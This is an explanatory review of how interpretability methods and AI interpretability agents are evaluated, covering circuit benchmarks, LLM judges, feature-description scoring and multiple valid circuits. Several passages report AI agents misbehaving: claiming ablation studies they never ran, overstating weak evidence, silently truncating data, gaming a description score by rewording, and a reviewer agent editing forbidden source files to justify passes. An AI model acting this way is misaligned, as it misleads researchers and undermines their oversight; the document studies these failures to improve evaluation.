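Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a score far above 1 at one circuit size can hide poor performance at another. They also propose a measure called compactness, based on how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. Each prompt counts only as right or wrong, so overshooting adds nothing, and a logarithmic scale gives small circuits more weight. But a circuit could still score well by giving right answers where the full model gives wrong ones.

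Neither comparison used a known circuit. The same is true of the MIB results in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which modifies the gradients in attribution patching, and of the circuit comparison in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which traces circuits from the model's representations of possible answers.

Like the studies by Tan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used known circuits. It introduces CircuitLasso, which infers edges from statistical relationships between activations, and compares it with attribution patching on 16 InterpBench networks. CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.90 true edges per network and added 0.44 false ones, while attribution patching with integrated gradients missed 1.65 and added 0.54. Missed edges also made up about 72% of the errors for plain attribution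 patching. On these small networks, most of the edges the methods reported were probably real, but their circuits were often incomplete.

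## What does it show when an AI agent reproduces published explanations?

Knowing a circuit's edges isn't enough to know what its components do. Researchers usually work that out by hand, one component at a time, but some now give the job to AI agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments. One way to check an agent is to give it a circuit that already has a published explanation and see whether it reaches the same one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent, graded it against six published analyses, and investigated what the grades meant.

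### How the agent works

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic. It receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the published circuit, so it doesn't have to find the circuit itself. It studies one component at a time with four tools. One reports which tokens an attention head attends to, and another carries out activation patching. The logit lens converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token. The fourth tool lists the position of every token, so that the agent can aim the other three. The agent starts with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten prompts, and then works in rounds:

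1. Analyse the latest results.
2. Propose three to five hypotheses about the component's role.
3. Choose experiments that could tell the hypotheses apart, including some on newly written prompts.
4. Repeat until one hypothesis seems settled, then write a short description of the role.

Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups those with similar roles and describes each group without running further experiments. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

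In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers in the indirect object circuit. It saw that the head attended mostly to the recipient's name. Its hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds the person who isn't acting, and that it favours names in certain positions. The agent then tried sentences in which one person talks or listens to another, reversed the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, but doesn't do this for things such as companies.

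### Three measures of agreement

Haklay and colleagues took their reference explanations from analyses of these circuits:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
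| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recalling which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first circuit has 18 heads instead of the original 26 because the team left out the backup name movers.

To compare descriptions, the team used GPT-5 as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two explanations say the same thing. The judge reads one of the agent's descriptions and picks the published role that fits it best. Two of the three measures depend on the judge:

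- Component functionality accuracy is the share of individual components whose descriptions the judge matches to the right published role.
- Cluster functionality accuracy uses the descriptions of the agent's groups. The judge matches each group's description to a published role. The group's score is the share of its members that really have that role in the published analysis, and the final figure is the average over groups.
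- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. It pairs each of the agent's groups with at most one published group, in whatever way gives the most overlap, and counts the share of components that end up in matching groups.

Suppose the experts list heads A, B and C as name movers and D and E as S-inhibition heads, while the agent groups A with B, and C with D and E. If the judge matches every head's description except C's to the right role, component functionality accuracy is 4/5 = 0.80. If it matches the first group's description to name movers and the second's to S-inhibition heads, the groups score 2/2 and 2/3, so cluster functionality accuracy is their average, 0.83. The best pairing of the agent's groups with the experts' groups puts four of the five heads in the right place, so component assignment accuracy is 0.80.

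One of the last two measures can change while the other stays the same. If the judge had identified the first group as S-inhibition heads, cluster functionality accuracy would have dropped to 0.33, but component assignment accuracy would still have been 0.80. If the agent had instead given C a group of its own and described it correctly, cluster functionality accuracy would have been 1, but component assignment accuracy would still have been 0.80, because the published name movers can be paired with only one of the agent's groups.

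Some of these tests are easier than they look. In the Greater-Than reference, one group contains all eight heads and the other contains all four MLP layers, so a system could sort them perfectly by component type alone. Claude also groups components separately for each token position, and the published groups are usually divided the same way. In the indirect object circuit, this is enough to separate the previous token heads from the rest, because no other group acts at the word after the first "John".

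The judge can also match an inaccurate description to the right role, because it only has to pick one of two to seven roles. In its final description of the name mover, the agent wrote that the head carries structural information and not the identity of a particular name. According to Wang and colleagues, the head copies the name itself, and the agent's own logit lens results had shown the head strongly promoting that name. A judge could still reasonably choose "name mover" as the closest role, and the mistake would not lower the agent's score.

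### A tie with a simpler system

For comparison, the team built a system that designs no experiments. A fixed script applies the same tools to ten prompts, and the patching uses prompts chosen at random from the task's dataset. Claude then reads all the results and describes the component in a single pass.

Haklay and colleagues ran the analysis three times for each task and the grouping five times for each analysis. Both systems agreed fairly well with the published explanations, but not consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-pass system, so the thousands of experiments it chose to run did not consistently improve agreement. Barez and colleagues similarly report that activation oracles, a recent tool for interpreting a model's activations, gave interpretability agents no clear advantage.

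Haklay and colleagues attribute the tie partly to a weakness in the test. The agent revised its hypotheses and checked them on new kinds of sentences, which the one-pass system couldn't do, but the test scored only the final descriptions. This is a fair complaint, but careful experiments are valuable mainly because they lead to better explanations, and the comparison doesn't show that these did. Researchers could find out by testing the agent's additional claims. For example, the published description of the name movers doesn't cover companies, so comparing the agent's description with it can't show whether the agent was right to exclude them.

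### Errors in the published labels

The agent sometimes disagreed with the published analysis for good reason. Head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M is the only previous token head in that model's indirect object circuit, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

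The label comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether circuits stay the same as a model trains. Tigges and colleagues measured each head's average attention to the preceding token. They counted a head as part of the circuit only if it scored above 10% on the test for its role and ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right name. They acknowledged that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but pointed out that applying the same ones throughout training still shows how far the model's behaviour changes. A lenient threshold suits that purpose, but it is a poor standard for checking an explanation of a single head.

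The 42% figure comes from general text, whereas the label describes the head's role in one kind of sentence, where it could attend to the previous token more reliably. The figure therefore doesn't prove the label wrong. McDougall and colleagues found a similar difference with the negative name movers, whose role looked narrower on the indirect object task than on ordinary text. But an agent that accurately described the head as only sometimes attending to the previous token could lose a mark, and with 14 heads in the circuit, each mark changes the score by about seven percentage points.

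The box task has the same problem on a larger scale. Each prompt lists the contents of several boxes, and the model must name what is in one of them. The published analysis describes 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. The best head attended most strongly to the right object 90% of the time, but 28 did so in fewer than half of the examples, and one did so in only 2%. For another head, the logit lens gave the highest probability to a wrong object 66% of the time. Many of these heads may still help a little, since the model could add up their weak contributions. But the single label covers heads that behave very differently, and a system that described them one by one could lose marks for reporting those differences.

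### Recall and guesswork

The papers may also have been in Claude's training data. To find out, the team asked it to describe the indirect object circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It named the original paper and placed at least 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups, with the correct layer and head numbers. It also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate token heads.

GPT-5, the judge, described the circuit less accurately from memory. For example, it said that one of the negative name movers lowers the subject's logit, but Wang and colleagues found that these heads lower the logit of the right answer. If a judge already has its own version of the answer, that version might affect how it compares two descriptions.

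The agent's ordinary work wouldn't have revealed this knowledge. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, although the one-pass system once wrote "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, which might have suggested that they weren't copying. Researchers who want to know whether a model remembers a paper therefore have to ask it directly, and even a denial doesn't prove that it doesn't.

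Claude didn't recognise the box task, even though the team asked repeatedly, but it still suggested that early heads would link each object to its box, later ones would store and move this information, and the last ones would find the box being asked about and copy its contents. This broadly matches the published analysis. Claude placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, while most of the published heads for that step, the value fetchers, are in layers 15 to 25. However, the agent wouldn't need to guess the layers because it is told which component it is studying. For a well-designed task with a few possible roles, a plausible guess may be enough to satisfy the judge.

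If Claude recites a correct explanation, the explanation is still faithful, because faithfulness depends on the network and not on how Claude came to know the explanation. But people build such agents to explain circuits that nobody has studied, and a recited answer is no evidence that an agent can do that. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests its agent on small networks with built-in circuits, and leaves out the two that perform the indirect object task.

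### Adding noise to the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent was using its experiments at all. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they mixed the result of each experiment with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

reported result = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The systems receive the true results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. If Claude were only reciting the paper, its accuracy should hardly change as α rises.

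Both systems' accuracy stayed nearly the same up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. The fall rules out the possibility that the systems were only reciting published explanations, because a system that ignored its experiments would have done equally well with meaningless ones.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 90%, and the shuffling moves that 90% to a random word such as "carpet". At α = 0.7, the agent would see about 63% for "carpet" and 27% for "Mary". On the next prompt the random word would be different, but the recipient's name would again be near the top. Anyone who compared several prompts could work out what the head does, even without having read the paper. Haklay and colleagues accept that the steady accuracy could come from memory or from working out the head's role despite the noise.

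The test also can't rule out a mixture of evidence and memory. Claude might use the results to recognise which of the remembered roles a head has. Its accuracy would then fall once the results became unrecognisable, even though it could never have worked out the roles without the paper. Misleading results could also have led it to abandon answers that it knew. Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a useful further check, because it makes any remembered head numbers useless without changing what the network computes. Claude could still remember the list of roles, however, so only an unfamiliar circuit would fully separate memory from reasoning.

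### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to grade the agent's groups without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights determine what it writes to the residual stream. The team swapped each set between every pair of heads in a circuit, ran the model on 40 prompts, and measured how far its probabilities for the next token moved:

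distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping query and key weights + √JSD after swapping value and output weights)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In the indirect object circuit, head 0 in layer 10 is a name mover, and the other name movers were closer to it than heads from other groups were.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

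silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

Here a is the head's average distance from the other members of its group, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the distances are swapped, it is −0.75. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

The table gives these scores, with the best run in brackets. The last column is Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its component assignment accuracy. A value of 1 means the two measures rank the groupings in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

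| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-pass system | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
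| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

Greater-Than is missing because the measure covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to one group. Random groups score below zero because b always refers to the nearest other group, so a score near zero is better than chance.

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that they reflect something real about the models. But their scores are low for a measure that can reach 1, and on the colour task they are close to the two systems' averages. On three tasks, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts'. Either the experts' groups could be improved, or the measure sometimes gives high scores for something other than a shared role.

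For Pythia-160M, the silhouette score did not correlate significantly with agreement with the experts (p = 0.81). The published analysis of that circuit puts four of the 14 heads each in a group of its own. A head alone in its group has no value for a, so by convention it scores 0 whether or not it belongs alone. That could weaken the correlation, and so could errors in the labels, such as a wrong label for the disputed previous token head.

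Swapping has other limits. Two heads would seem interchangeable if they hardly affected the output on these prompts, even if they did different things. Heads with the same role in distant layers might seem different because each is adapted to the residual stream at its own layer. The measure also scores only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that could help researchers choose the most coherent of several runs when they have no published analysis to consult.

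### Rerunning the research

Other researchers have tried to grade the agents' process, which Haklay and colleagues' scores leave out. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) described agents that reported running ablation studies when their code showed they had not. Tan argued that reviewing and trusting the agents' work had replaced running experiments as the bottleneck.

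Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a study that Tan co-wrote, introduce an automated reviewer called MechEvalAgent. It receives the plan, code, data and final report of a research project and applies a checklist of pass-or-fail questions in three areas:

- For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the effects are large enough to matter.
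- For reproducibility, it runs the code and then repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the report. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones.
- For generalisability, it has up to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the findings also hold.

The team tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate established work, including the indirect object circuit and modular addition. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten were code repositories from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects with the same checklists, one reviewer per project.

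In the indirect object replication, the agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the expected circuit. But in the agent's own test, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. If only conclusions were compared with the paper, an agent could do well by listing the published heads and announcing success, whatever its own experiments had found.

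Running the code exposed less obvious problems too. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got 0.72. The human reviewer had missed this discrepancy. In a study of how models recognise unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit had only 73% as much effect as ablating random components.

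MechEvalAgent's judgements matched the human reviewers' on more than 80% of the checks in each area, while versions that couldn't run code matched them only about 45% of the time on average. The full version found 67 of the 87 failures that people had identified. Only the human reviewers noticed, for example, that an agent had based a neuron's reported effect on one translation task instead of the average over the whole study. The full version also reported 51 other failures, but some of these may not be real, because the team ran every evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. The reviewers rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also designed it.

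This is still a comparison with human judgement, but many of the questions have answers that anyone can check, such as whether a notebook runs or a number comes out the same. It is less clear what a pass would establish about an explanation. An agent could misinterpret a patching result, and a second session of the same model could repeat both the experiment and the misinterpretation. In early runs, the reviewer also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the team had to restrict its access to those files. Bai and colleagues therefore treat a failure as more informative than a pass.

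### Scoring what the agent finds

Another approach compares the agent's answer with an expert's but doesn't require them to match. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on Gemma 2, a language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder had separated the model's activations into 131,072 features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, the agent had to find the feature that represents it best. Without internet access, the agents wrote test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one feature. The team then compared it with an expert's choice by measuring what both features do. An agent could therefore choose a different feature from the expert and still score as well or better.

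One measure was how well the feature distinguished texts that express the concept from other texts, including misleading ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. The score is AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 100. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts' features. A second measure was how far adding the feature to the model's activations made its output express the concept. The best agent on this measure, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The set-up may explain part of this second gap, because the agents could see only how features responded to text and couldn't test their effect on the model's output, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for changing that output. In the team's analysis, the agents could design experiments that ruled out false candidates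 but often misread the results, a weakness that better tools might not fix.

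## Can known circuits be used to grade explanations written in words?

A known circuit identifies the components that carry out a task, but grading a written explanation also requires comparing meanings. One researcher might write that a head averages over earlier tokens, and another that it calculates the share of earlier tokens that are "x". Both could be true, and Haklay and colleagues point out that equally valid explanations can differ in how abstract they are. A grader has to decide whether the vaguer explanation is correct, partly correct or too general to count.

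### Describing functions whose code is known

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem without circuits. The researchers asked AI agents to describe 2,275 functions with known rules. Of these, 1,000 work on numbers, 1,000 work on strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. One of the imitations responds to words about road transport. Another gives a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The agents can't see the rules, so they choose inputs, look at the outputs and write a description. For the number and string functions, they also write code.

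The team graded code by running it and comparing its outputs with the real function's. For descriptions, they used a multiple-choice test:

1. Give a language model the agent's description, such as "maps countries to capitals".
2. Show it three input-output pairs, one from the real function (Germany and Berlin) and two from other functions (Germany and Europe, ruby and red).
3. Ask which pair fits the description best.
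4. Repeat with ten sets of pairs and record the share of right choices. Guessing would score about 0.33.

An agent based on GPT-4 scored 0.82 for its descriptions of string functions but 0.23 for its code. Programming mistakes may explain part of the gap, but Schwettmann and colleagues also acknowledge that vague descriptions can pass the multiple-choice test. The agents almost never discovered exceptions such as South America, yet they scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without. Only two of the ten sets tested the exception, so a description that left it out could pass the other eight.

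Asking a language model to compare two descriptions directly was no stricter. GPT-4 judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" described the same function. A multiple-choice test can distinguish the two descriptions, but only if the wrong options include something like "aeroplane". If the options are "bus", "skiing" and "Athena", both descriptions fit only "bus".

To make the test cheap and repeatable, the team trained a small open model, Vicuna, to do the choosing. When given the true descriptions, Vicuna picked the right pair more than 95% of the time for every type of function. People also took the test on 50 of the imitation functions, and their scores for the agent's descriptions correlated with Vicuna's at about 0.9. But the team had trained Vicuna on true descriptions of the benchmark's functions, so it might be less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

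Even a strict version of this test would check only what a function does, not how it does it. The description "adds two numbers with a modulus of 59" would get full marks for both the Clock and the Pizza networks.

### Labelling the parts of built circuits

Khan and colleagues graded descriptions of the parts inside a network. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose circuits come from known programs. The circuits have 163 components in total, usually one or two each. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to the program step that it implements, wrote a short note on its role, and gave it one of five labels:

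| Label | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | 72 | Transforms the value at each position separately |
| Combiner | 33 | Merges two or more signals |
| Aggregator | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example as a count |
| Indicator | 15 | Detects whether a token has some property |
| Router | 11 | Moves a value from one position to another |

They also built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It receives the list of components and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and studies one component at a time:

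1. Write and run code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. Propose a role for it.
3. Design and run an ablation or patching experiment to test the proposal.
4. If the result contradicts the proposal, try another, up to three in all.

The agent sees the five labels only after it has studied every component. It then labels and describes each component and states what task the whole network performs.

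A program checks the labels. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each component description with the reference note and score it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). They also mark the task description right or wrong. The lower of the two scores counts, because Khan and colleagues consider it worse to reward a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one. If the judges give 2 and 1, the description gets 1, which becomes 0.5 on the final scale from 0 to 1.

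The team ran HyVE with four different language models:

| Model | Labels | Component descriptions | Task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

A system can score fairly well on the labels just by knowing which components are attention heads and which are MLP layers. Every attention head in the benchmark is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer has one of the other three labels. Calling all the heads aggregators and all the MLP layers mappers would score (32 + 72) / 163 = 0.64 without any experiments. Qwen3-Coder scored only slightly more than this, and its descriptions were mostly wrong.

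An agent can also name the task without understanding the circuit, because it has example inputs and outputs. HyVE is instructed to trust these examples if they conflict with what it found in the components. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE. It named the task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The component descriptions are therefore the best test of whether an agent has explained the mechanism, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

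### A right label with a partly wrong description

In the running-fraction network, one of the 84, an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. In HyVE's description, the head collects the marks from earlier positions and turns them into a running fraction, which fits the correct label, aggregator. However, the description also states that the head attends mostly to positions that contain "x", whereas in the program it attends equally to every position so far. Khan and colleagues use this description as their example of a score of 1 out of 2.

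The mistake matters because it would change the answer. For the input x a x x, equal attention gives the right answer, 3/4. If each "x" received twice as much attention as the "a", the average would be 6/7, and some other part of the network would have to correct it.

But the program doesn't fully determine what happens inside the trained head. The head could in principle attend unevenly while a later component corrects the result. A judge who has only the reference note and the agent's description can't rule this out, because that would require looking at the head's attention pattern.

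### Where the agents failed

Khan and colleagues checked each stage of HyVE's work by hand on a sample of 17 components. They rarely found problems with the initial proposals. With the three commercial models, these proposals almost always followed from what the agent had observed.

The agents were worse at testing their proposals. For the running-fraction head, one plan was to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. This could show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all positions or mostly to those with "x", so it would not have exposed the mistaken claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude, but only about half of its code ran. The agents often got array dimensions wrong, misused the software tools, or miscounted positions because of the extra token at the start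 of each input.

The tests added fairly little to the scores. When the team removed the testing stage, the scores for component descriptions fell by 0.07 for Claude, 0.06 for Gemini and 0.01 for each of the other two models. Most of the score came from the initial proposals, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't show that the agent could tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

### Do the judges agree with people?

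Two computer science graduate students rated the four models' work on the same 17 components, without knowing which model had produced it. Khan and colleagues compared the lower of the two students' ratings with the lower of the two LLM judges' scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for the component descriptions and 0.80 for the task descriptions. The students agreed with each other more closely, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.96. On a larger sample from GPT-5.4 and Claude alone, agreement between students and judges was similar, at 0.75 and 0.86.

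The component scores showed little sign that the judges favoured their own writing, as language models sometimes do. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions an average of 0.48, while Gemini gave them 0.58. Each judge scored its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

These figures are good evidence that the judges apply the scoring rules much as people do. They aren't evidence that the reference notes are right, because the students and the judges used the same notes. The students also found some judgements hard. Their kappa was only 0.37 when they rated whether a planned experiment would test the agent's proposal, and the team left that rating out of the benchmark's official scores.

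### A trial on Llama 3

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. They chose a circuit for adding three numbers, described in a published study that one of them co-wrote. That study located the circuit but didn't give every component a role, so they ran their own ablation and patching experiments to work out the roles of ten components. The reference was therefore again based on researchers' interpretations rather than on a program.

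Five of the components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head that carries the first number cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. A main head and two backups carry the third number. The team deliberately included four components whose outputs seem to point towards the answer but whose removal hardly affects it. A correct description has to say that these four are redundant.

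Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude first proposed that one of the backup heads was a main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head did no harm, so Claude proposed a backup role instead and confirmed it by removing the other two heads as well. Gemini, which had written the best component descriptions on the benchmark, often assumed that a component caused the answer because its output resembled the answer. In the built networks, every listed component has a job in the program, so this assumption rarely lowers an agent's score. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that scores on built circuits carry over to ordinary models.

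### Experts who scored below the machines

Researchers have also graded descriptions without a reference explanation, by testing whether a reader can use them to make predictions. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of descriptions for 27 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Gemma 2. One was Delphi, a widely used program that shows a language model some texts that activate a feature and asks what they have in common. Another was an agent that could run its own experiments. The third was human interpretability experts, who could write test sentences and strengthen a feature to see how the model's output changed.

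The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then used each description in two tests. In detection, it predicted which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it received texts with certain tokens marked and predicted whether the feature is active on those tokens. A third score compared the embeddings of descriptions and texts.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
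| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one of the 27 features. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling because many features have no simple meaning. A ceiling could explain why all three sources did worse on features that respond to many different tokens, but not why the experts did so much worse than Delphi, because both described the same features.

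### Is the score or the expert at fault?

One feature responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi described it only that way, and its description scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". Their description scored 59%. Any text that contains "so far" fits both descriptions, and the other phrases are uncommon, so a careful reader should have done almost as well with the experts' description, even if they were wrong about "to date". The most likely explanation is that Haiku applied the longer description badly.

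Another feature makes the model predict a word related to applications. The experts described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi described the kinds of text that activate the feature and scored 85.5%. The scorer may not have made a mistake here, because detection tests only whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, so a true statement about the feature's effect on the output doesn't raise the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their effects, and they consider the automated descriptions of all of these features wrong.

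The agent's behaviour is also evidence against the score. It reworded one description 45 times to gain about two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

This doesn't prove that the experts were right. Parkhamchuk and Payne judge the experts' descriptions better by five criteria of their own, such as covering edge cases, and report only informal checks of accuracy. A description that a reader can't apply is also flawed, even if it is true. But the reader here was Haiku, a small language model. Asking people to make the same predictions from both sets of descriptions would show whether the experts' descriptions were unclear or Haiku failed to apply clear ones.

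*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in detection and fuzzing scores reflects lasting differences between features, where 1 is ideal. Across paraphrases of the descriptions, the figure for detection was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on another, but for fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27, so fuzzing scores depend heavily on wording. Across new samples of activating texts, the figure for detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, so the score for a single feature, such as the one for "so far", could change a lot with other texts. Average scores were much more stable, which makes the experts' deficit of 27 points on detection harder to dismiss as chance.

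Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can do well at fuzzing without a description. In 1,001 stored tests of features from GPT-2 small, the texts that didn't activate the feature had more marked tokens, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and knew how many the non-activating texts had, was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of text), compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. When Chen removed this clue, the score of the one original scorer that could be retested hardly changed, so that model had probably not been using it. The clue would also be the same for every description of a feature, so it can't account for the experts' low scores. But it means that a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a description unless the scorer also does much worse with a description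 of a different feature.

When a feature is best described by its effects, researchers can test those effects directly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced detection and fuzzing, also proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether a description matches how the output changes when researchers alter the feature. Intervention scoring identified good explanations for some features that the other scores had missed. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had a tool for such experiments but seldom used it, because the results didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores.

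## Is there only one correct circuit?

Comparing a method's circuit with a single reference circuit treats every difference as a mistake, which is fair if the network does the task in only one way. But if two circuits explain the behaviour equally well, a method that finds the one not used as the reference gets a low score for a correct answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither of the two main kinds of benchmark accounts for this possibility. Tests on built-in circuits count only the intended mechanism as correct, while tests that reward small circuits are based on the assumption that further shrinking leads to one essential core.

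### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

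They started with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, then searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. They tested the matches using interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues introduced for training networks to follow a program. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

In another of their XOR networks, two researchers could locate the same algorithm in different neurons and both get perfect scores. The algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. The second neuron in the first hidden layer carried "not both", but either the first or the third neuron could serve as "at least one".

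The same network also had a circuit with 24 interpretations. To interpret a neuron as a logic gate, researchers have to choose a cut-off above which its output counts as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.6 when neither input is true, 0.2 when one is, and −0.2 when both are. The neuron means "neither input is true" if the cut-off is 0.321, but "the inputs are not both true" if it is −0.003. Méloux and colleagues list both cut-offs for one neuron in this circuit, and a similar pair for its neighbour. In one interpretation the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither", and in another the meanings are swapped. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the later neurons can compute it from these two neurons under either interpretation.

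The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

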